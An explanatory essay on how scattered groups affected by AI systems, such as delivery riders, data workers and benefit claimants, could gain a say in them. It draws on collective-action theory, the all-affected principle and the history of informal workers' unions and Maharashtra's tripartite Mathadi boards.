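# How dispersed affected groups can influence the building and deployment of AI systems

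## Who is affected by AI systems and who decides about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to write text, rank applications, set prices or hand out work. A small number of companies build the most capable ones. Many other organisations, from delivery platforms to welfare agencies, buy or adapt such systems for their own use. The people affected far outnumber those who build or use the systems, and most have no say in how a system should behave or where it should be used.

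Some of those people have somebody to speak for them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can negotiate with the supplier, and a newsroom union can bargain over what the publisher does with AI. The members of a *dispersed affected group* bear the effects of a system, but they are scattered and share no employer or institution that represents them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) uses the related term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems and are influenced by them without any direct contract. The two categories only partly overlap, since the paper's 12 interviewees included researchers and developers, who usually have an employer and some say in these systems.

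### Five groups

Delivery riders are the most familiar case. Riders are *platform workers*, who get work through an app that assigns tasks and sets or influences pay. Under *automated management*, the platform's software offers the job, calculates the fee and can suspend the account. In October 2026 nearly 40 drivers for the South African online retailer Takealot gathered at a pickup hub in Pretoria and switched off their apps, after almost six months of failed talks about pay and fuel costs. They said the base rate had been 27.50 rand a parcel for more than four years (Thorne, *Takealot delivery drivers switch off apps in Pretoria*, 2026). Riders often cannot see the rules that determine their pay. In Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, a dozen European organisations ask the delivery companies Deliveroo, Uber and Just Eat to publish a register of the algorithms that manage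 riders and to give the main reasons for each automated decision.

*Data workers* label images, write sample answers, rate a model's replies or screen violent material so that developers can train and check their systems. Many live in a different country from the developer and work for a contractor or subcontractor rather than for the company that decides what the work is for.

AI affects benefit claimants when a public agency uses a model to estimate the risk of fraud or error in their claims. Officials then investigate or suspend the claims with high scores, and a claimant may learn only that the money has stopped. Child welfare agencies use comparable predictive tools. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which parents who took part in the design described more fully how such a tool could go wrong.

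Speakers of a small language are harmed mostly by omission. When a language has few texts online, a model has little to learn from and writes it badly, and checks that catch dangerous answers in English may miss them in the smaller language. This probably happens because developers gave other languages priority, not because anyone decided to treat these speakers worse.

The last group is people harmed by a system they never used, such as a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake sexual image or a tenant whom a landlord rejects because of a screening score. Design researchers class them as "indirect stakeholders". They have no membership list, and most of them do not know they belong to the group until they have been harmed.

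### The decisions and who takes them

Different people make the decisions that shape an AI system. First, a developer's staff choose which texts, images and recordings the model will learn from, and contractors collect or label some of this training data. This choice largely determines how well the model will handle a language with few speakers. It also determines how much data work there is and, through the price the developer offers the contractor, roughly what that work can pay.

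The *specification* comes next. It is the written account of how the system should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Company staff write these documents, and the company decides when to change them. Developers have sometimes asked samples of the public for their views, but the developers decided what to adopt. A delivery app or a fraud model may have no such document, only a formula and a threshold that a manager or an official approved. If an agency lowers a fraud model's threshold, investigators catch more fraud but also stop payments to more honest claimants, so somebody has to decide how many wrongly stopped payments to accept in order to catch more fraud.

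Developers also do most of the testing, along with outside evaluators they choose to let in. The opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies would fund it, and they say it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, while no agency would oversee the new authority. Whoever runs the tests also chooses what to test for, and will miss a fault that appears only in one small language, or only among people with irregular incomes, if they don't think to test for it.

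A *deployment decision* is a decision to put a system to use, change its use, limit it or withdraw it. Usually more than one organisation is involved. The developer decides whether to release a model and to which customers, and an agency, platform or landlord then decides to use it for a particular purpose. A score may pass through a developer, a software vendor and a ministry before it reaches a claimant, and each can blame another when something goes wrong. To withdraw a system, the developer can retire the model or the deploying organisation can stop using it, and in some places a regulator or court can order either of them to act. None of the five groups is included in any of these decisions by default.

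### Why the usual channels fail

People who dislike how an organisation treats them can usually leave, insist on their contract, join a union, vote or sue. Leaving works when they have an alternative. A delivery rider can log off, but loses that income in a city where one or two apps handle most orders. A welfare claimant cannot switch to another agency, and a person shown in a fake image has no relationship with an organisation to end.

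Contracts help only people who have one and could bargain over its terms. Riders accept terms the platform wrote. Data workers have contracts with an intermediary that did not design the system. Ajmani and colleagues also cite earlier work that found terms-of-service agreements too broad to produce real consent. These agreements are often the only link between a developer and the people whose writing it trains on.

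A union needs an employer with a duty to bargain. Platforms generally treat riders as independent contractors, which in many countries puts them outside collective bargaining law. Self-employed people who agree on a common price may also break competition law. Worldwide compliance with freedom of association and collective bargaining rights also worsened by 6.4 per cent between 2015 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth*.

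Voters can influence AI companies only through legislation, which is slow. Austin cites American polls in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and contrasts these majorities with private meetings between executives and officials. Austin's complaint is on behalf of the majority, whereas dispersed groups are also often too few to win a vote or live in the wrong country to cast one, like a data worker in Nairobi who cannot vote in California.

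Lawsuits require a known defendant, evidence and money, and people who don't know that a system has scored them cannot challenge the score. Public enforcement can overcome many of these obstacles. In September 2026 DoorDash agreed to pay more than $115 million to over 260,000 couriers, after New York City found that the company's pay system had left out some of the time they spent waiting for orders or completing trips. The settlement also lets the city inspect the company's pay data for three years (Novaknown, *DoorDash Counted the Delivery, Not All the Work. NYC Sent the Bill*, 2026). The payment averages about $440 a courier, too little for most individuals to hire a lawyer over. The couriers got it because the city already had a minimum-pay rule for delivery work and an agency to enforce it, protections that most dispersed groups lack.

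### Olson's account of collective action

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for why 260,000 people with the same grievance would need a city government to pursue it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act together to further a common interest. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that people with a common interest would do so, much as one person acts for himself.

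Suppose a delivery app changes how it rounds distances, and each of its 200,000 riders loses 50 cents a week. Over a year, each rider loses $26 and all of them together lose $5.2 million. Suppose a $300,000 campaign, enough to pay for a lawyer, a statistician and an organiser, would certainly restore the old rule. If the riders shared the cost, they would recover about seventeen times what they spent in the first year. But a rider who paid for the whole campaign would spend $300,000 to recover $26 that year. Even a rider who gave up six hours of work at $15 an hour to help would lose $90 in pay and end up $64 worse off, even if those hours decided the outcome.

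The riders could split the cost of the campaign at $1.50 each. But one rider's $1.50 makes no visible difference to whether the campaign succeeds, and if the old rule returns, it returns for everyone, including those who gave nothing. A rider who thinks only of the money will keep the $1.50 and hope that the others pay. If they all reason this way, the campaign never starts. The company doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the whole $5.2 million and can sensibly spend a good part of it on defending the new rule.

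Suppose a group of *n* people would share a total gain *G* equally. One member can raise the chance of success by *p*, but must give up time or other resources worth *c* to do so. That member can expect to benefit overall only if *p* × *G*/*n* is greater than *c*. As the group grows, *G*/*n* shrinks, and *p* normally shrinks too.

Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives two conditions under which groups do act. The first is that the group is small. If an industry has two large firms, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying, so each may find it worth doing alone, and each has reason to bargain with the other. The second is a *selective incentive*, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person has contributed. Some unions make membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations have collected dues out of the rebates that farmers get from cooperatives,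 and doctors' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Poor and unemployed people are the least able to use such incentives. The unemployed cannot make membership a condition of employment, and they have no workplace where they would naturally meet. Olson notes that Adam Smith had already made this point when he wrote that country people, "dispersed in distant places, cannot easily combine together".

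Olson called the groups that never organise the "forgotten groups" and gave migrant farm labourers as an example. The five groups here seem similar, though the comparison is imperfect. The Takealot drivers did act, and 40 people at one hub are the kind of small group in which Olson expected some voluntary action, because members can see who has turned up. His argument also assumes self-interest. He granted that altruists might behave differently but thought this rarely mattered in practice, which is a strong claim about people who campaign for their own language.

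Benefit claimants are another difficult case for the theory, because losing a month's income is a serious loss. But Olson's distinction between private and shared gains still applies to them. Winning back one's own payment is a private gain, and people do appeal for it. Getting the agency to change the scoring rule would help every future claimant equally, so no single claimant has enough reason to pursue it. One would therefore expect many successful individual appeals but no change to the scoring rule.

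### Who ought to have a say

Olson explains why such groups stay silent. Political philosophers have separately asked whether anyone owes them a say, mostly in discussing the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form and applied it to governments. Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle* that many theorists now extend it to companies, charities and other private bodies, an extension that covers AI developers.

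In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin worked out the consequences of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He began with the problem that someone must settle who belongs to a group before the group can vote on anything. The group cannot settle this by voting, because the same question would arise about that earlier vote. The principle seems to offer a way out, but its most natural reading, which counts only those whom the decision actually affects, is circular, as Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*.

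If only people affected by a decision's actual outcome are entitled to take part in it, nobody can list them until the decision has been made. For example, a developer might have money to improve its model in only one of two small languages, and only speakers of the language it picks would notice any change. This rule also wrongly counts speakers of the other language as unaffected because nothing changes for them, even though their complaint is that they were passed over.

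Goodin's remedy was to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. That brings in both sets of speakers, along with people who have an interest in anything else the developer could have spent the same money on. Goodin accepted the result, which was to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that it was impractical and proposed looking for the nearest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that we cannot work out which boundary comes nearest to an ideal that has no boundaries, and that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries.

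Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others vote on it, the million can outvote the thousand. Goodin thought this harmless because people with no stake would vote more or less at random, and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that such people often vote from prejudice or from mistaken ideas of their own interest. Lagerspetz's argument seems stronger, and it matters for AI because when a developer surveys the general public about its model, unaffected respondents can easily outnumber the few whom a given rule will hurt.

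*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower version, which would include people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. Applied to companies, this version avoids the circularity, because one can list a developer's powers before it uses them. The resulting list of affected people is manageable for a welfare agency's scoring model but still enormous for a general-purpose model with users all over the world.

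The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, which holds that only those subject to a rule deserve a say in making it. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that women should be able to enter the legislature because the state could send them to the scaffold. The chapter *Who Should Decide?* (2024) distinguishes two senses of being subject to a rule, namely being forced to comply by threats of sanctions and being commanded by someone with recognised authority. Claimants qualify in both senses. Riders and data workers plausibly do too, if we treat a company that can suspend an account as something like a government. Speakers of a small language and people in fake images do not qualify, because nobody commands them to do anything. Excluding them makes the principle tidier, but of the five groups, these two have the fewest other protections.

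According to *Who Should Decide?*, neither principle works as a general rule. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone else's choice of spouse but has no right to vote on it. Affected people can often claim only that the decision-maker should take their interests into account, and who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice. The same reasoning applies to benefits. It would be strange to let a claimant vote on his own claim, but claimants as a group could reasonably help decide which errors the scoring model should avoid.

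Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire. When a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The remedy could be, for example, a vote, a right to speak, a union, or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects. All five groups meet this condition, but they need not all get the same remedy. Riders might reasonably ask to be represented when the platform sets pay, while a duty to test for the harm before release could be worth more to bystanders than representation.

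### Informal work

AI governance has little experience of giving such groups power. The world of work has much more, chiefly among *informal workers*, whose work is not covered, in law or in practice, by employment protection or social insurance. The 2023 international statistical standard is slightly wider and also includes work outside the tax system, as People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* explains. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, expected about 2.1 billion people to work informally in 2026, Lennon reported in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (2026). Informal workers made up 57.9 per cent of the world's workers in 2025, a share that has barely changed since 2015, according to the United Nations. The share ranges from nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa to 3.6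 per cent in northern, southern and western Europe. Formal businesses employ informal workers too. Among dependent contractors, who are self-employed on paper but rely on another business for their work, the ILO found informality rates close to 100 per cent in many countries. Many platform workers fit that description, so riders are often informal workers themselves.

Informal workers are a useful precedent because they faced the same problem much earlier. A porter who carries sacks for a different trader every day, or a woman who sews at home for a middleman, has no single employer to bargain with and often nothing in writing. Such workers are numerous, scattered and poor, which on Olson's account makes them among the least likely people to organise. Some organised anyway, and a few won a formal share in decisions. Porters in the Indian state of Maharashtra, for example, won theirs through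 the Mathadi boards, on which workers, traders and government all hold seats. These arrangements have run for decades, long enough to show both their achievements and their failures. The precedent is closest for riders and data workers, because businesses need their labour and they can withhold it, though at some loss to themselves. It is much less useful for benefit claimants and people shown in fake images, who have no labour to withhold.

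## How workers without an employer organised

In 1971 a small group of women who carried cloth through the wholesale market in Ahmedabad, in western India, asked the Textile Labour Association for help with their pay. The association was India's oldest and largest textile workers' union, but these women did not work in a mill. They were migrants who lived on the street, and shop owners paid them by the job. Ela Bhatt, a lawyer at the union, sat with them in the market and then wrote a newspaper article about their wages. The Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), which grew out of this, is probably the best-known union of informal workers in the world.

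### The founding of SEWA

The cloth merchants answered Bhatt with an article listing the fair wages they said they paid. According to SEWA, the women's wing of the union copied the merchants' claims onto cards and handed them out throughout the market, so that head-loaders could confront merchants with those claims. Women who dealt in used clothes heard about this and came with their own grievances. More than a hundred of them met in a public park and proposed forming an association.

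They wanted to register the association as a trade union, but the state labour department refused. Officials asked whom the workers were organising against if they had no employer. The registrar also objected to an all-women union, according to *The blood, sweat & tears it took to build a bottom-up relationship* by Pat Horn, a former coordinator of the street vendors' federation StreetNet. SEWA replied that a union exists to unite workers and does not need an employer. The department registered SEWA on 12 April 1972, with about 600 paying members. Bhatt later said that persuading the registrar took almost a year (DW, 2014), but SEWA's own dates leave room for only about four months.

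The officials' position had some legal basis. Indira Jaising, a lawyer who represented SEWA, writes in *Ela Bhatt* (The India Forum, 2022) that the Trade Unions Act of 1926 did not provide for unions of the self-employed and still does not. SEWA got round this by arguing that its members worked, which nobody could deny, and leaving aside whom they worked for.

SEWA opened a bank for its members in 1974. In 1981 its parent, the textile union, expelled it. Horn attributes this to SEWA's support for lower-caste students during caste riots, while SEWA also mentions the diverging interests of mill workers and unorganised women. SEWA had belonged to the national and international federations only through the union, so it lost its place in them. It recovered, and by the time Bhatt died in 2022 it had more than 2.1 million members in 18 Indian states (Mittal South Asia Institute, 2022).

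### Becoming a party that others had to deal with

Poor and scattered workers have organised, though on Olson's account this should be rare. Most began by finding one another in a place they already shared. For the head-loaders, this was the cloth market. Waste pickers, who collect paper, metal and plastic from rubbish and sell it for recycling, met at dumps and scrap shops. In Pune, south-east of Mumbai, 800 waste pickers and travelling scrap buyers held a convention in 1993 and founded a union, the Kagad Kach Patra Kashtakari Panchayat (KKPKP).

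Workers without a shared workplace can sometimes create a meeting place online. *Informal worker organizing with information technology* (Saperia, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2023) describes "Lads and Gangs", a Facebook group where tens of thousands of mostly self-employed British builders look for jobs. The moderators, who are also builders, usually reject advertisements below a certain rate, which has in effect set minimum rates for different kinds of work. Contractors accept this because the group is where they can find builders. Data workers have tried something similar with Turkopticon, a site for reviewing the people who post online tasks.

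In the decade after its founding, KKPKP and several academic institutes counted the waste pickers and measured how much waste its members kept out of the city's trucks. *Integrating Waste Pickers into Municipal Solid Waste Management in Pune, India* (Chikarmane, 2012) reports that each waste picker gave the city about $5 worth of free labour a month, and that together they saved it $316,455 in transport costs. Chikarmane worked with the union, so these are one side's figures. Still, because of them, officials who had seen the waste pickers as a nuisance had to consider what it would cost to replace them, and in 2002 the city began paying for their medical insurance.

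Who does the counting also matters. India's social justice ministry had profiled about 380,000 waste pickers by April 2026, while WIEGO, a research and support network for informal workers, estimates there are 2.2 million. Under new national rules, each city must also draw up its own list. Governance Now's *Cities are rewriting their waste rules. Waste pickers must be written in* (2026) warns that unless officials link the lists, a woman with a ministry card could still be turned away from her own city's sorting centre.

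Identity papers gave individual workers a way to use the count. KKPKP issued photo cards and persuaded the city to endorse them, which authorised the holders to collect recyclables. Ahmedabad's street vendors had receipts from years of fines by the police and the municipality. Bhatt brought bundles of these to Jaising, and in court they proved that the women had long traded on the same streets. Judges eventually ordered licences for vendors who had been there before a set date.

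Dues funded the organisation and showed who belonged to it. According to SWaCH, the cooperative that KKPKP later founded, each member of the union pays an annual fee and an equal amount towards life insurance, and can get interest-free loans and help with her children's education. These benefits are selective incentives in Olson's sense, but they did not end free-riding. In 2012 the cooperative asked members for 5 per cent of their earnings, and 1,243 of 2,055 paid it regularly.

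Once members had paid, they could choose their leaders. A body whose members pay dues, elect its leaders and can remove them is a *membership-based organisation*. Horn thinks established unions finally accepted informal workers' groups because they were organised this way, after years of dismissing them as charities for the poor. A charity can know a great deal about waste pickers, but it answers to its donors, so a city that makes a deal with the charity cannot be sure the waste pickers will keep to it.

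Finding an opponent was harder for people without an employer. They usually picked whoever controlled something they needed. For street vendors and waste pickers that was the municipality, which controlled the pavement and the rubbish. Manufacturers did profit from the work of women who rolled bidis (cheap hand-rolled cigarettes) at home, but called them independent contractors or even partners. Officials then kept SEWA out of tripartite talks between workers, employers and government because its members were not "employed". SEWA challenged the exclusion in the Delhi High Court and won.

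### Pune: a contract with the city

By the early 2000s Pune was failing to meet national waste rules, and the city was considering private contractors. KKPKP proposed door-to-door rubbish collection by waste pickers, rather than asking the contractors to hire its members. The city provided door-to-door collection to only 7 per cent of households. A pilot began in 2005. The union then set up SWaCH, a worker-owned cooperative, which signed a five-year agreement with the city in 2008.

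Under the agreement, households paid the collectors 10 to 30 rupees a month, and the collectors kept whatever they earned from selling recyclables. The city supplied equipment, sorting space and a grant for running costs, and paid about 4.38 rupees per household a month. By 2012 members worked four to six hours a day and earned an average of 72,000 rupees a year (about $1,300). They also controlled the cooperative. Members held 14 seats on its board, the city and the union held two each, and representatives met monthly to settle policy by consensus. Governance Now reports that SWaCH currently has about 3,900 members, most of them women, who serve around a million homes and businesses.

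The city never fully kept its side of the agreement. It had promised to subsidise collection in slums but was reluctant to pay. It also approved two plants that burn waste, which need the paper and plastic that collectors would otherwise sell. Because the agreement expires every few years, the city can change the terms when it renews. Punekar News (2024) reported that the version running to January 2029 sets a 500-rupee fine for a waste picker when rubbish is left in public places, and lets other organisations work in Pune. If rubbish is left three times in a row, an official can take away SWaCH's work in the area.

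In September 2025 the city sent its own vans to collect waste in the Viman Nagar district. Bhikaji Londhe had collected from about 150 households there for seven years, earning 25,000 to 30,000 rupees a month, and lost the work in a day. Some residents told him officials had threatened to fine them if they kept giving him their waste, according to Punekar News' *Pune Waste Pickers' Livelihoods Hit as PMC's 'Vishwas 2025' Campaign* (2025). City officials had reportedly assured the waste pickers that the new system would include them.

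SWaCH had less success in neighbouring Pimpri Chinchwad, where it began a similar service in 2010. A year later the city hired a company to collect in two other wards without charging residents. People in SWaCH's wards saw no reason to pay for what their neighbours got free, and SWaCH ended its agreement in October 2012. It then persuaded the city to make contractors hire the displaced workers at the minimum wage. But the contractors paid them 50 to 100 rupees a day when the minimum was 254, and falsified attendance records, in one case recording a single day for a woman who had worked 23.

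KKPKP obtained the records under India's freedom of information law and held a sit-in without interrupting collection. On the sixth day the municipal commissioner met the workers and ordered payment through proper bank accounts. The union filed a claim for the missing wages in 2016, but the city paid only in 2024, by which time 32 of the waste pickers had died, Biswas (2024) reported in the *Indian Express*. These workers were employees with a legal minimum wage, but they were easier to cheat than the members in Pune, who had owned the service and collected the fees themselves.

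### Bogotá: a right won in court

Waste pickers in Bogotá, Colombia, relied on judges more than on officials. They had formed a federation of cooperatives, the Asociación de Recicladores de Bogotá, in 1990. Colombia's 1991 constitution lets anyone ask a judge for quick protection of a fundamental right, without a lawyer, and the Constitutional Court can review the judge's decision. When the city put rubbish collection out to tender in 2002, it set conditions that only large companies could meet, and the association went to court.

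The Constitutional Court ruled in 2003 that the city had a duty to help waste pickers, a poor and marginalised group, compete for the work they already did. The court left the existing contracts in place but ordered the city to include waste pickers in future tenders. The city did little, and in 2011 the association returned to court. The judges suspended a much larger tender and told the city to produce a plan for including waste pickers. From March 2013 Bogotá paid them for each kilogram they collected, on top of what scrap dealers paid them. A national decree extended payment to other cities in 2016.

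This gain was more secure than Pune's, because a mayor can let a contract lapse but not a constitutional right. However, after the first ruling, it took ten years and a second round of litigation before the city paid waste pickers. The payments also go through registered organisations, which must keep accounts and meet technical standards. The court could not ensure that waste pickers controlled these organisations, and waste pickers' leaders have complained that scrap dealers set up their own associations to collect the money.

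### Voters rather than employees

For *Informal Labor, Formal Politics, and Dignified Discontent in India* (2013), the sociologist Rina Agarwala drew on about 300 interviews with informal workers, union leaders and officials. She found that informal workers directed most of their demands at the state. They asked for welfare, such as health care, housing and school grants for their children, more than they asked employers for higher wages. They organised in neighbourhoods instead of at work, and spoke of their rights as citizens.

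It makes sense for informal workers to bargain with the government rather than with employers. A construction worker may have a different contractor every week, and a contractor who faces a strike can hire someone else the next morning. Politicians, however, stay in one place and need votes. Workers who accept informal jobs and keep working can offer a government electoral support and freedom from strikes in return for recognition and welfare.

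Agarwala compared bidi rolling with construction in three states. Bidi workers work at home and have a long history of unions, while building workers move from site to site. Organisations in both industries still used much the same strategy, and their gains depended mainly on which state they were in. Workers gained most in Tamil Nadu, where the two main parties competed hard for poor people's votes and both supported economic liberalisation, the opening of markets to private business. Maharashtra's governments also favoured business, but parties there competed less for the votes of the poor as a group, and workers made only small gains. Workers gained least in West Bengal, although a communist-led coalition governed the state from 1977 to 2011. The coalition was in little danger of losing an election, so it didn't have much need to win their support.

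She concluded that success required parties that compete for mass votes and a government committed to liberalisation. Liberalisation usually weakens unions, but she reasoned that a government that wants flexible, cheap labour to attract investors benefits from organisations that accept such work, and will provide welfare in return for their cooperation.

The argument about party competition seems stronger than the one about liberalisation, but with only three states, it is hard to separate either condition from the states' other differences. Tamil Nadu, for example, had generous welfare programmes for other groups too. Agarwala found only small gains in Maharashtra, yet waste pickers in Pune, a city in that state, did rather well by saving the city money when courts were demanding better waste collection. So votes are one source of leverage among several, and a group with few votes may still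 make gains if it does work that an authority would otherwise have to pay for.

### The route to international standards

Bhatt and her colleagues also wanted rules that no single state or city could undo, so they turned to the ILO. Governments, unions and employers' associations negotiate conventions there, which are treaties that bind the countries that ratify them. Informal workers had no representatives of their own in these negotiations, so SEWA went through the international federation of food workers' unions, whose general secretary was sympathetic, and used that connection to put home work on the agenda. It also formed a network called HomeNet with groups of home-based workers in countries including Australia, Brazil and Britain.

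Many unions were hostile because they thought home work undercut factory wages, and American garment unions had campaigned to enforce a ban on it. Employers opposed a convention outright. In 1996 they boycotted the committee discussions and, Horn writes, spent the time lobbying delegates to abstain. Abstentions do not count towards the quorum, so enough of them would have invalidated the vote. HomeNet's lobbyists had already talked some unfriendly governments into abstaining, and now had to go back and beg them to vote no.

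The Home Work Convention passed with more votes than it needed, but it covered only people who work at home for somebody else. It left out women who made and sold goods on their own account, and they were nearly all of the home-based workers in Africa and Latin America. Only 13 of the ILO's 187 member states have ratified it, and India, where the campaign began, has not.

The campaigners were more successful at winning recognition than binding law. In 2002, the year StreetNet was launched to bring street vendors' organisations together, they won a vote on an ILO resolution stating that own-account workers are workers. Employers had wanted to class them as entrepreneurs. In 2006 the main international union confederation admitted SEWA. Domestic workers then won a convention in 2011 with the support of the whole union movement, and about 40 countries have ratified it. Horn explains the difference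 by saying that domestic workers have an employer, so trade unionists found their cause much easier to understand. The trade unionists' difficulty with workers who had no employer was a milder form of the objection the Ahmedabad registrar had raised almost forty years earlier.

### Weak points

These organisations depended heavily on a few people. Bhatt led SEWA from 1972 until 1996. In Pune the waste pickers turned to Baba Adhav, an activist who had earlier built the Hamal Panchayat, a union of headloaders. It was still Adhav who met the municipal commissioner when the vans arrived in September 2025, and he died that December at 95, according to The Week's *Activist Baba Adhav a powerful voice of voiceless dies in Pune* (2025). A leader who will put in the first money and effort without expecting to recover them is a good answer to Olson's problem. But neither Bhatt nor Adhav came from the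 trades they organised, and members may defer too readily to such leaders. The India Forum's *Baba Adhav* describes young activists following his advice out of respect even when they disagreed, though it adds that this often led to better results.

Outside funding also caused problems. Union federations in Ghana and Zimbabwe opened desks for informal workers, which helped them find funding. Horn writes that in some countries the desk officers began to speak in place of the elected leaders, and the two sides quarrelled over the funds. SWaCH's staff depend on the city they negotiate with, because it pays much of SWaCH's administrative costs. Under an earlier renewal described by GlobalRec, the city paid up to 32 million rupees a year.

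Migrants are easily left out, even though the movement began with migrant head-loaders. Agarwala's strategy works through votes, and an Indian who moves to another state for building work often stays registered to vote in the home village. Politicians in the state where the migrant works do not need that vote, and politicians in the home state do not control the worksite, so neither group has much reason to listen. City identity cards and waste pickers' registers can also exclude newcomers.

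The most serious doubt is about what the workers won. A school grant or health card is useful and stays with the worker when the contractor changes. But it doesn't change pay or hours, and the business that benefits from the work may contribute nothing. Agarwala sees dignity and recognition in these bargains, and many of her interviewees probably had no better offer. Still, a government that gives benefits in return for votes can cut them after an election, and a health card doesn't make it easier for a worker to refuse a low rate. The British builders' Facebook group offers no benefits and has no legal standing, but it does influence the price of a day's work.

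## Tripartite boards: a seat in setting pay and conditions

In 1969 porters in Maharashtra won a say in rates that merchants must pay by law, whereas the moderators of a Facebook group can only discourage low rates. The Government of Maharashtra's *Maharashtra Mathadi, Hamal and Other Manual Workers Act* (1969), usually called the Mathadi Act, provides for *tripartite boards*, public bodies on which workers, the businesses that use their labour and the government all hold seats. The Act covers porters who carry loads on the head (*mathadi*) or on the back or shoulders (*hamal*), whether or not they have an employer. Officials in neighbouring Gujarat would soon refuse to register SEWA because its members had no employer.

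The boards gave porters a real say in setting their pay, especially in Pune. But in most of the state, a single official has acted in place of the board for about two decades.

### From the docks to the markets

The model came from the port of Mumbai, then called Bombay. Labour contractors supplied the gangs that loaded and unloaded ships, and disputes between dockers and shipping companies multiplied in the 1940s. According to *I Will Not Auction My Back!* (Chikarmane and Narayanan, 2023), Placid D'Mello, a port employee who became a union leader, proposed that a board of workers, employers and officials regulate the work. The Dock Workers (Regulation of Employment) Act followed in 1948 and provided for a register of dockers and for dock labour boards, each with an advisory committee that had equal numbers of government, worker and employer members.

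Newly independent India had passed laws on wages, factories and insurance, but these protected only employees, and the porters in the city's markets and mills weren't anyone's employees. Most were farmers and farm labourers from the west of the state who came to the city in gangs, often from one village or family. A foreman, the *mukadam*, found the work, collected the money and shared it out. Many porters slept where they worked and went home for about four months of the year.

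Porters in Pune formed the Hamal Panchayat, a union led by Baba Adhav, in 1955. After years of unrest, it won its first agreement without any special law. This was a contract with the Poona Merchants' Chamber that contained 15 rules and fixed rates for 46 tasks (Marshall, Shamir and colleagues, *Key findings of the Transferability of Mathadi Board’s project*). Annasaheb Patil led a similar movement in Mumbai.

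The porters also had political influence. Many belonged to the same caste group as leading politicians in western Maharashtra, and they kept close ties with their home villages. Chikarmane and Narayanan think the state's first chief minister expected a concession to calm the markets and earn the ruling party goodwill in the countryside. That fits Agarwala's argument about votes, but the porters also had leverage because traders could not sell goods that nobody would unload.

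### Employees in law

In 1962 a union told the state government that about 900 businesses in Mumbai were using 20,000 porters. The union asked for regular wage scales, permanent jobs, pensions and medical benefits. The government appointed a committee with members from a merchants' chamber, a mill workers' union and the labour department. The head of the industrial tribunal led the committee, which reported in 1965.

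The committee found that hardly anyone wanted porters to become ordinary employees. Mills, factories and merchants showed a "positive reluctance" to hire them directly, and only a few agreed after the committee pressed them. Porters were reluctant too, although their union had asked for permanent jobs. Adhav summed up their position as "I will not auction my back". They were paid by the piece and could work for whoever had goods to move, and they did not want to give that up for a job with one firm.

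The committee concluded that the "only alternative is to make the workers into employees in law." Porters would keep working for many merchants, and a special statute would give them the benefits of employment. The committee preferred a new law because changing the definitions of "worker" and "employee" in three existing Acts looked too complicated.

It also strongly recommended cooperatives. A porters' society would send members to merchants who needed them, collect their wages and a contribution from the merchants, and run a welfare fund. Two such societies already existed, one with 438 members, but they had kept the foreman's role, and men whom big merchants favoured got more of the work. The government took up the statute but not the cooperatives. Porters would therefore sit on a state-appointed body, while waste pickers in Pune later owned their organisation.

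### How a board works

The Act applies only to the trades listed in its schedule, such as loading and unloading in grocery, cloth, vegetable and iron markets. The state must then publish a scheme and appoint a board for each trade and area. Mumbai's grocery markets got a scheme in 1970 and Pune's in 1974, but other districts waited decades. The state added onion sorting to the schedule in 1984 and sugarcane harvesting in 2015. Ten years later, the porters' federation said the sugar industry was still completely unregistered, according to *Hamals resent change in ‘their’ law in Maharashtra* (Mukherji, 2025).

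Once a scheme is in force, both porters and the businesses that use them must register. Under the Pune scheme, registration costs a porter one rupee and a business 25 rupees. The Act calls the business an "employer", which, where no contractor is involved, means whoever has ultimate control of the establishment where the porter works. *Labour user* is a better name for a business that benefits from someone's work without being their employer by contract. A registered labour user tells the board how many porters it needs and may not take on unregistered ones. Any contract in which a registered porter gives up rights under the Act is void.

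Workers and labour users have equal numbers of seats on the board. The Act limits officials to one-third of the other two sides' combined total, although Chikarmane and Narayanan describe the government as a third equal party. Pune's board has six union members, six members from business associations and two officials, where the Act would allow up to four. The officials can decide the vote when porters and merchants disagree, but porters and merchants can outvote them by voting together. However, the state government nominates every member, picks the chair from among its own representatives and can give the board binding written directions.

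The two sides negotiate piece rates, which bind the whole sector in that area. Boards revise the rates every three years. Marshall and colleagues consider porters' earnings in Pune high for informal work. They found a range of 7,000 to 45,000 rupees a month, which is so wide that an average would be more useful. Several Indian states have since adopted the tripartite board for platform workers, but without its power to set pay.

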